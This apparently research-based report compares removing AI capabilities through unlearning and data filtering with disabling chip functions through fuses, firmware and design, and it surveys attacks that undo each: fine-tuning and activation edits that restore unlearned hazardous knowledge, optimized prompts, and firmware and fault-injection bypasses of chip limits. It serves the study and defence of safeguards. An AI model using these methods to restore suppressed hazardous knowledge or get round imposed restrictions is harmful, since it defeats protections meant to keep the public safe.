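# Removing AI capabilities in hardware or in model weights, and how hard each is to undo

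## What it means to remove a capability from a model or from a chip

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as answering expert questions about pathogens or finding flaws in software. Developers and regulators sometimes want to remove a capability because it would be dangerous if misused or because an export rule forbids selling it. A developer can alter the trained model so that it stops answering certain questions. A chipmaker can switch off some functions of the chips that run the model, or leave them out of the design, so that certain computations run slowly or not at all. In either case, somebody may later restore what was removed. How hard that is, and who can do it, depends mostly on whether the change was made to the model or to the chip.

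### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running text through the model, measuring how far its predictions are from the real text, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes facts into the weights one at a time, and a person can't look up a fact in any particular weight. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of the same process on a smaller set of examples. It typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to earlier work on regulatory thresholds cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

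Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Trainers show it examples of such requests paired with refusals, or have people rank its answers and then reward the model for giving the kind they preferred. What the model learned earlier about viruses or explosives stays in the weights, even though the model now declines to discuss it. In *Position*, a paper on controlling what models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) class both techniques as suppression because a determined questioner can still draw the answer out.

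Unlearning is more ambitious than training a model to refuse, because it aims to remove the capability itself. The developer adjusts the weights until the model does badly on a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and as well as before on a separate retain set. If this worked completely, getting past a refusal would not give a questioner access to the capability. In practice, researchers have often reversed unlearning, sometimes with very little further training.

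Information can't be deleted from a model the way a record is deleted from a database, because no known method cleanly locates one piece of information in the weights and removes it (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without that document, which is very expensive at today's scale. Retraining also works only for discrete items that someone can find in the training data. A general skill, such as working out how to synthesize a toxic molecule, draws on patterns spread over many harmless documents, and a retrained model may regain some of it by generalizing from the data that remains.

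Bogen and colleagues argue that most of what researchers now call unlearning in generative models is suppression, and has more in common with safety training than with deletion. Siddiqui and colleagues say that unlearning does aim at removal, but often leaves traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge. The two papers differ more over terminology than over the facts, because Bogen and colleagues define a method by its result, while Siddiqui and colleagues define it by its purpose. Purpose is the more convenient basis for a definition, because a developer knows it from the start and may not learn the result for years. Testing may not settle the question quickly, since a model that fails a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. Siddiqui and colleagues list certifying that knowledge is absent among the field's open problems.

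### Fuses, antifuses and masks

A chip function is something the hardware can do, such as perform a type of arithmetic, link to other chips, or access a block of memory. It has a specific location that an engineer can find on the chip's layout, unlike a fact in a model's weights. Chipmakers use several kinds of physical structures to set whether a function works.

A fuse is a narrow strip of conductor that an electric current changes permanently. Older designs used metal links that a laser cut before the chip was packaged. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes a version that a chip can program electrically after packaging and that needs no extra manufacturing steps. It is a strip of silicon with a thin layer of a cobalt compound on top. A 200-microsecond pulse, peaking at about 10 milliamps, heats the strip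 to an estimated 850 °C and pushes the cobalt towards one end. This raises the resistance from about 120 ohms to a few million ohms, a difference that a small sensing circuit can easily detect, so each fuse stores one bit. The change does not reverse in use because the high resistance keeps the current during later readings too small to push the cobalt back.

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an open circuit, with a thin insulator between two conductors. A high voltage programs it by breaking through the insulator, which leaves a permanent conducting path. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, put the programming voltage at roughly 6 to 10.5 volts. Modern antifuses use the insulating layer that every transistor already contains, so they too add no steps to manufacture. They have also continued to work as chips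 have shrunk. Chou, Li and colleagues, in *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS*, report one in a 5-nanometre process that holds its data for ten years at 125 °C.

A mask-defined connection is built into a chip during manufacturing and needs no programming. The factory prints each layer of the chip by shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask. The pattern determines where the wires go, so every chip made from the same masks has the same wires. Some memories store data this way, which is cheap in large volumes, but nobody can change the data after the chip is made.

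Fuses and antifuses are a form of storage. *A Look at Metal eFuses* (Gibb, 2015) reports that Intel's, for example, can hold program code, configuration data and cryptographic keys. The stored bit is permanent in the ordinary sense, but whether the function it governs stays off depends on what reads the bit and what happens next.

### Four places to stop a chip function

The easiest place to disable part of a chip is in ordinary software. A driver is the program on the host computer that operates the chip, and firmware is software stored on or loaded into the device to set it up. Either can write a value into a register, a small on-chip memory whose contents turn other circuits on or off. Anyone who can write a different value can turn those circuits back on. ASRock's BC-250, a cryptocurrency-mining board with a processor derived from the PlayStation 5's, came with some of its compute units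 (the repeated blocks that do graphics arithmetic) disabled. A patch to the driver's register settings, posted on GitHub, made all 40 usable, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASRock BC-250 used for Steam Machine duty gains third-party hack*.

In firmware enforcement, the maker burns a value into a fuse on the chip at the factory, and firmware reads the value at startup and applies the corresponding limit. Nvidia documents a broadly similar fuse field on one of its platforms. The production line burns it, software cannot program it, and it holds a number tied to the security level of Nvidia's own firmware. The number has an effect only if a program reads it and acts on it, so an attacker who takes control of that program can leave the fuse unchanged and ignore it. The Taiwanese site KOCPC reports that a researcher did something close to this in 2026 to the fused limits of the CMP 170HX, an Nvidia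 mining card. Makers also have a reason to prefer limits that run through software, which let them use the same silicon in several products. *Secure Reconfiguration Of Hardware Device Operating Features*, an Nvidia patent application by Cheng, Gupta and colleagues (2021), describes a "virtual fusing register", alongside a security processor, that selects a server's operating mode.

A fuse can also control a circuit directly through a wire, for instance by feeding a logic gate that passes a signal only while the fuse is intact. No program stands between the fuse and the circuit, so an attacker must get at the wires. A set of AMD graphics cards roughly illustrates the difference. A tool called CUINFO re-enabled disabled compute units on some of the cards but failed on others. TechPowerUp guessed that AMD had turned some units off in firmware and cut others off with a laser, but it inferred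 this from where the tool worked, and its report included no confirmation from AMD. A buyer could tell little from outside, because both kinds of card had fewer working units than the full chip.

Architectural removal means leaving the function out of the circuit design, so the chip contains no dormant copy to switch back on. An owner can only imitate the function with the chip's other circuits, usually more slowly, or buy a different chip. Few of the chip restrictions discussed in policy debates have been built into a chip's circuit design. Ansari notes that chips designed with networking limits do not exist yet, although a company could develop them.

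### What each approach can reach

A fuse cannot remove a model's knowledge of pathogens, because a question about anthrax and a question about baking yeast send the same kinds of multiplication through the same circuits, just with different numbers. A fuse that disabled the multipliers would stop both answers, along with everything else the chip did. Outside monitoring has a similar limit. Ansari reports that classifiers can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic, at least when the customer is not trying to hide it. This identifies the kind of computation, but according to an assessment Ansari cites, no one can currently confirm the details of a workload without looking at the customer's code or data.

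Unlearning also cannot stop a chip from training another model. A developer who removes virology from a model changes one file, and the processors that ran the old version can still train a new model on virology papers as fast as before. Bogen and colleagues describe the control that unlearning gives as "localized to the model", meaning that changes to the weights cannot govern even how people use that model's outputs.

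Chip limits can still remove capabilities indirectly. If a model does not fit in the memory a chip can reach, none of its capabilities are available on that chip, including the harmless ones. Both approaches therefore remove more than their target. Unlearning tends to damage a model's knowledge of related subjects, which makes virology a hard case because the same knowledge helps people design vaccines. A chip limit affects every program that needs the missing function. There is reason to work on the weights if the concern is a particular kind of answer, and on the chips if the concern is who can train large models at all.

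### Four kinds of attacker

In security, an "attacker" is anyone who wants a removed capability back, from a hobbyist with a second-hand mining board to a hostile state. Ansari sorts attackers by resources, into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and nation-states, but sorting them by what they can access is more useful for comparing models with chips.

A user who can only send prompts reaches the model through a chat window or a paid interface. They can rephrase a request, disguise it as homework, or paste missing facts into the prompt for the model to reason from. Supplying the facts works even if the model no longer contains them. The company running the model can use filters to block these attempts.

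Anyone who has a model's weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them, can run the model without the filters around it and fine-tune it on anything. Ansari observes that once a developer has released weights openly, nobody can recall or patch them.

A chip owner with software access controls the computer that holds the chip, and can install a different driver, write to registers and try to load altered firmware. Many chips have secure boot, a startup check that accepts only firmware carrying the maker's cryptographic signature. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, has such a check, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. To load altered firmware on a chip with secure boot, the owner has to find a mistake in the checking software.

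A laboratory with physical access to a chip can work on it directly, using equipment that varies enormously in price. Cheaper tools disturb the supply voltage at a chosen moment so that the chip skips a check. *Security through Transparency*, a paper on attacks against the Raspberry Pi company's RP2350 microcontroller, reports that such faults, induced by voltage, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, re-enabled disabled processor cores. A focused ion beam is much more expensive, and can image a chip, cut it and deposit material on it at very small scale.

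These positions overlap only in part. A laboratory that owns a chip normally has software access to it too, and anyone with a model's weights can also prompt the model. But having the weights doesn't help someone undo a blown fuse in a chip, and even the best-equipped chip laboratory has no special advantage in getting a model to output information about viruses after unlearning.

### Counting the cost of restoration

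Some removals take hard work to undo once and none to undo again, and others take the same work every time. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

total cost of restoring *n* copies = *F* + *n*·*m*

The fixed cost *F* covers everything an attacker has to do only once, such as finding a flaw, writing a tool, or working out which training data bring the knowledge back. The marginal cost *m* is what the attacker spends on each copy after that. For *n* copies, the average cost per copy is *F*/*n* + *m*, which approaches *m* as *n* grows.

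Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive give a physical example, though their attack reads secrets out of an antifuse memory and does not itself restore a function. They first studied blank chips to learn the memory's layout, which is part of *F*. Each target then takes about a day of preparation and a few hours on a focused ion beam, which is *m*. Their paper also shows how quickly *m* can fall, since they estimate that extracting one 256-bit key with the older technique of slicing out the bits and imaging them under an electron microscope would cost more than half a million dollars. If a manufacturer puts the same key in every chip, an attacker needs to extract it only once, so the laboratory work moves from *m* into *F*.

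For model weights, *m* is close to zero from the start, because the restored model is a file that whoever pays for the fine-tuning can upload and anyone else can download. Suppose, using made-up figures, that restoring an unlearned model costs $1,000 and sharing it costs nothing, while a laboratory attack on a chip costs $10,000 to develop and $1,000 for each chip. One copy then costs $1,000 for the model and $11,000 for the chip. Ten thousand copies cost $1,000 for the model and just over $10 million for the chips. A software unlock for a chip falls between the two, since the patch also spreads for free but each copy still needs a physical chip containing the dormant circuit.

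The number of models or chips that someone must restore depends on the danger. A group that wants help with a pathogen needs only one restored model, so *F* is the only protection, and it lasts only until someone publishes a restored version. But a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of AI chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit that many one by one with an ion beam, and worries more about a backdoor that someone inserts during design or manufacturing, which would be a fixed cost spread over an entire production run.

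Neither Ansari nor Siddiqui and colleagues require removal to be impossible to undo. Ansari's standard for commercial and non-state attackers is that getting round a restriction should cost more than complying with it. Siddiqui and colleagues answer the objection that removal from weights is futile by arguing that a higher cost still stops most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. This argument is stronger for chips than for openly released weights, because a high *m* burdens every attacker separately, while a high *F* burdens only the first one who is willing to share.

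## Unlearning hazardous knowledge, and how quickly it returns

Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses one benchmark, WMDP, and one method, RMU, as the baseline for comparison. RMU lowers a model's WMDP score nearly to the level of guessing and leaves its general knowledge almost unchanged. But it is very easy to undo, and later methods have only partly fixed this.

### The WMDP benchmark

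*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous facts, the team wrote questions on closely related material, such as earlier steps in a line of research or single components of a cyberweapon, and experts removed any they judged sensitive. The team kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private check. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for hazardous knowledge.

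The benchmark measures knowledge more directly than the ability to use it. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably can't help much with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together.

The forget set consists of the scientific papers that the question writers drew on for biology, and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. It does not include the questions themselves. The retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets on ordinary biology and computing, but unlearning worked better with text on other subjects, because closely related text could reteach the model what it had unlearned.

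### How RMU works

A language model is a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, a layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes it on to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, picks one layer and fine-tunes the model to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

loss = average over forget texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* · average over retain texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

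This is the form that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, give, in slightly different notation. Its parts are:

- *h*(*x*) is the layer's activations when the model reads text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model on the same text.
- *u* is a random direction, chosen once and then kept fixed. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), it has length 1 and its entries come from a uniform random draw.
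- *c* sets how far along that direction the activations should go. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets this distance according to the size of the original activations.
- The double bars with the square are squared distance, so each term grows as the activations move away from their target.
- *α* sets how much preserving the retain set counts against disrupting the forget set.

The forget term is zero when every hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations, *c*·*u*, and the retain term is zero when the layer's activations for ordinary text are the same as before unlearning. RMU's predecessor, CUT, which Li and colleagues describe, used a less arbitrary direction: the model's activations for a prompt that called it a novice at, for example, penetration testing, minus those for a prompt that called it an expert.

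RMU's loss doesn't refer to particular facts or to where the model stores them. A model can satisfy both terms of the loss by learning to recognize hazardous subjects and produce noise when one comes up, while most of its knowledge stays in place. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes RMU models as outputting gibberish once they detect hazardous content.

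The benchmark results look good. Łucki and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 64.4% on the biology questions before RMU and 29.9% after. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 tasks, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But a small drop in the average can hide large drops in some subjects. Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved most of the model's performance in college biology and computer science but greatly reduced its scores on virology and computer security.

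CUT also seemed hard to reverse in early tests. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answers out of the unlearned model's activations, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also tried GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. GCG succeeded on the original 34-billion-parameter model within 50 steps, but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The GCG test used only one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity, and the researchers had not adapted the search to unlearning.

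### Ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues adapted the attacks. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can change them or interfere with the activations while the model runs. They also assumed access to the original model, which is reasonable because they wanted to find out whether the knowledge was still there, though an attacker who has the original has no need to repair the unlearned copy.

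They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model its developers had published. The second was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. The third received ordinary safety fine-tuning by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer refusals to answers. Its training data covered only the hazardous subjects and harmless material. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, except in the last row.

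| | RMU | NPO | DPO (safety fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack (original model: 64.4) | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| One direction per layer removed from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimized text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Selected weights removed | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
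| MMLU before any attack (original model: 58.1) | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, 80% of what DPO had removed and 66% of what NPO had removed. RMU was easier to undo this way than DPO, the safety fine-tuning method that unlearning was supposed to improve on. NPO was harder to undo than either, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU and more than 8 for DPO. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

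With a direction removed from its activations, the RMU model scored as well as the original. This is even stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the attack doesn't change the weights, so the model can't have learned the biology during it. Łucki and colleagues concluded that both unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, as safety fine-tuning does. Bogen and colleagues likewise hold that most unlearning in generative models is suppression.

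Researchers already knew that safety fine-tuning was weak. Łucki and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can reverse it, and Arditi and colleagues (2024), who traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Łucki and colleagues added the finding that unlearning fails in similar ways.

Later papers describe the ten-example experiment differently. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) say that Łucki and colleagues used ten examples from the forget set and 1,000 from the retain set, and they credit the result with ten unrelated examples to another group. In the original paper, the ten examples came from the retain set. Its main results table also has a row for fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set, which may be the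 source of the confusion. Calling the ten examples "unrelated" is also slightly too strong, because Łucki and colleagues give general biology as an example of what a retain set contains. The examples had no hazardous content but may have come from a neighbouring subject.

The multiple-choice scores may overstate how useful a restored model is. Łucki and colleagues took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, and some attacked models picked the right letter but could not hold a conversation. This caveat applies mainly to the optimized text, which is also the only item in the table that could reach people without the weights, since whoever finds it can share it with anyone who can type a prompt. For someone who has the weights, fine-tuning on ten examples takes very little effort and only needs to be done once.

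### Hidden knowledge and deleted knowledge

A fine-tuning attack leaves some doubt about where the recovered knowledge came from. If the attacker trains on hazardous text, the model may have learned the material again, and even harmless text might contain a hint. Counting the training steps doesn't remove this doubt, because nobody knows how many steps a model that had truly lost the knowledge would need to relearn it.

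Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. For example, unlearning has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the true answer, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

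Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test approximates it. The researchers collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and split them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on *T* alone, and then test it on *V*. Since the facts in *T* carry no information about the facts in *V*, the fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the answers. If accuracy on *V* rises, the facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning, and the fine-tuning must have reversed a general tendency not to give them.

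Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, with 628 facts in *T* and 157 in *V*. They used historical dates, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. Besides RMU they tried gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better, and a method that trains it on wrong answers. They considered only models that had kept at least 95% of their original accuracy on the retained material. To score the result they used

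recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on *T* ÷ accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same fine-tuning

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on facts the model had learned in its original training. Stronger unlearning did not help much. The model recovered the historical dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on material the model was meant to retain to 25%.

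The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge returned, because the accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 57%, or about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. The conclusion stays the same, but the scale in this example runs from roughly 38% to 100%.

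Unlearning seemed to work better on facts that the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it invented birthdays for invented people and then tried to remove them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the two other methods had rates below 35%, which suggests that they had removed most of the information. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks that teach a model fictional facts and then measure how well it forgets them, because hazardous knowledge in real models mostly comes from the original training.

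A control model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on one group after training on the other, so very little information leaked between the groups.

A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's essay explaining the paper, wondered whether the test is too harsh, because removing every trace of Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole whose shape exactly matched what was removed, and a little related training might then fill it in. A reply questioned whether that would be much comfort, since anyone misusing the model could fill the hole too. The reply is persuasive on safety, but the definition based on mutual information leads to the same conclusion more directly, because if the shape of the hole reveals the facts, they are still in the model.

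The test can also be too lenient. Deeb and Roger expect it to miss knowledge when a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because training on some facts would then not uncover the others. They built a model that hid certain birthdays but still gave others from the same list, and the test did recover the hidden ones, raising accuracy on them from 35% back to 83%. They are unsure how far this result applies to hiding that arises naturally. The test also requires separate facts, so it can't be used to assess a skill such as programming.

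### Methods from 2026

By 2026, researchers had proposed at least three ways to improve on RMU. One reduces the side effects of unlearning, another is designed to resist relearning attacks, and a third changes how the optimizer updates the weights.

K-FADE, the method in McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, concentrates on side effects. Most unlearning methods repeatedly nudge the weights to make the forget set less likely, and check the retain set on small samples as they go. K-FADE first estimates how much each possible change in the weights would disturb the model's outputs across the whole retain set. It then takes a few large steps of the form

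new weights = old weights + *η* · *G*⁻¹ · *g*

Here *g* is the direction that suppresses the forget set fastest, *G* is the estimate of disturbance, and *η* is the step size. Multiplying by the inverse of *G* shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb retained behaviour and keeps the rest. The exact *G* has one row and one column for every weight, which makes it far too large to store, so the method uses a compact approximation.

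Eight such steps on a single data-centre chip cut Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as the 30.4% reached with RMU. K-FADE changed the model less on unrelated text. Across 30,000 everyday instructions, McKinney and colleagues found that the model's word probabilities shifted from the original's by an average of 0.029 with K-FADE and 0.053 with RMU.

Despite this precision, McKinney and colleagues report that fine-tuning on various datasets still weakens the unlearning. They propose saving the difference between the unlearned and original weights and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning. This often restored the suppression, and it worked better than the equivalent step for other methods. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could use this approach, because it controls the final weights. The approach doesn't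 help once an attacker has a copy of the weights, because the attacker will not add the difference back.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, asked why relearning is so fast. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and sorted the directions in which these vary from most to least. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and unlearning had changed the model mainly along those. A relearning attack then reversed the changes in the dominant directions, often by more than 90%, and left more of the changes in the minor directions. Under a simplified model of training, they derive

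share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−*k*·*σ*²·*T*)

where *σ*² is the variance along a direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *k* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps to restore. The dominant directions are also the ones that many texts share, which helps explain why ten harmless examples can undo so much.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mostly on the minor ones. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's attack, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6, and on MMLU, where it scored 65.1.

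| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MLP Breaking is a different loss that pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original direction. CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, removes dominant directions from the weight updates. Most of the improvement over RMU comes from these two. Adding only MCU to RMU made almost no difference, but adding it to the best combination lowered accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%, not far above guessing. The model kept almost all of its general knowledge.

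These figures are much better than those Deeb and Roger found for any method on knowledge from original training, but it is less clear whether the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues' own formula implies that the minor directions also come back if the attacker trains for long enough, although they also argue that an attacker could not rebuild them reliably even then. The gap in the test also matters here, because MCU moves the changes into directions that different texts share less, and knowledge hidden that way might be just the kind that training on other facts fails to uncover. A low score after this attack could therefore mean either that the knowledge was deleted or that it was better hidden.

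The failure of earlier defences is another reason for caution. RepNoise, a 2024 method by Rosati and colleagues, adds noise to a model's harmful representations to make it resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings against it and recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model. According to Deeb and Roger, a second method, TAR, failed in its own developers' tests against a common form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. Outsiders may also find settings that defeat MCU. Until some have tried, its scores are best read as evidence that it resists one attack of a known size.

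The spectral updates of Choi and colleagues can be combined with RMU, NPO or gradient difference because they do not change the loss. Standard optimizers adjust each weight separately, while the spectral method adjusts all the weights in a matrix (a large table of weights) together, based on how the matrix transforms its inputs. Choi and colleagues tested it on two small Llama models with TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, and combined memorization, privacy and general usefulness into one score. When the larger model had to forget a tenth of the authors, the best spectral version of gradient difference scored 0.61, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary optimizer and 0.74 for a model retrained without those authors. NPO already scored 0.72 with the ordinary optimizer and gained only 0.01.

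They also report that relearning attacks recovered less of the forgotten material. But TOFU's facts enter a model through fine-tuning, as did the birthdays Deeb and Roger used, so this result may be weak evidence about virology that a model absorbed from thousands of papers.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found that none of the families of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider anything less insufficient for hazardous knowledge. That standard is probably stricter than some attackers require. Deeb and Roger point out that safety may only require making the information hard enough to reach, and RMU does stop a casual user who doesn't attack it. The standard is sensible for openly released weights, where unlearning can fail even without an attack. Xiao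 and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fan and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ordinary, unrelated tasks accidentally restored unlearned knowledge.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

Even if a method deleted every fact in its forget set, the capability could still return, because the model may be able to deduce the deleted facts from what it still knows. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without a particular chemical synthesis could rederive it from the ordinary chemistry it has kept. It might also find another route to a harmful substance, from different starting materials, that nobody thought to include in the forget set.

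A better unlearning method might defeat a relearning attack, but to prevent reconstruction, a developer would also have to remove the harmless knowledge that students, doctors and security teams use the model for. Li and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff with WMDP. They wrote chemistry questions for it but did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

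Barez and colleagues support their case with argument and don't measure how often reconstruction succeeds. The success rate probably varies a great deal by subject. In his essay, Roger lists biology, and virology in particular, among the kinds of information that are very hard to rediscover from scratch. He thinks a model with enough time to reason could probably rediscover other kinds, including, it seems, known classes of software vulnerability. If he is right, unlearning has better prospects in biology than in cybersecurity.

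Roger also describes two cases that removal can't handle even in principle. In the first, a model that helps students with hacking exercises has the same knowledge a criminal would want, and only the user's purpose differs. In the second, a model can relearn a deleted fact from the user's prompt or derive it while writing a long answer. He expects the second case to apply more widely as models become more capable, which would leave developers relying on monitoring what a model does with its knowledge.

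## Models that never learned the knowledge, or keep it in separable weights

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the hazardous knowledge, which is a large part of why the knowledge comes back so easily. A developer who plans ahead can keep the knowledge out of the training data, or steer it into a small set of weights during training and delete those weights afterwards. If the model has already been trained without these measures, the developer can apply unlearning and then train a new model to imitate the result. All three methods require more resources than RMU, but they have also resisted relearning attacks better, by amounts that vary a lot between experiments.

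### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology removed. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, included more instructional and specialist material.

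The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain two or more terms from a list, which another language model drew from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. In the second, a small classifier checks the content of the flagged documents. Filtering took only about 0.83% of the computation used to train a model, because more than 91% of the documents were not flagged and so skipped the classifier. The strictest version has no classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. A weaker version uses the classifier only in annealing, where it lowers the share removed to 4.96%.

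O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much data rather than too little. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do far better than chance without knowing any biology. They therefore used 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone, and a second set in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the second set, the filtered models did no better than chance.

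To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the forget set itself, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this better than any defence added after training, by more than a factor of ten. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology. (Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its own activations when it reads harmful text.)

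The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Filtering therefore makes the fixed cost of restoring the knowledge much higher than in the ten-example attack on RMU, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a group willing to spend a thousand times more.

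The filtered models' main weakness is that they can use missing information supplied in the prompt, even without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract got past every combination of defences.

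O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can search for the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is fairly convincing for single facts, but less so for a model that can gather fifty papers and work out how they fit together. A developer that hosts its own model could also use this weakness to control access, by giving vetted users a database of the missing material and withholding it from everyone else.

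The team also mixed false biology into the annealing data, so that the models would be misinformed as well as ignorant. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text about biology, even when false, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

### Why filtered models relearn slowly

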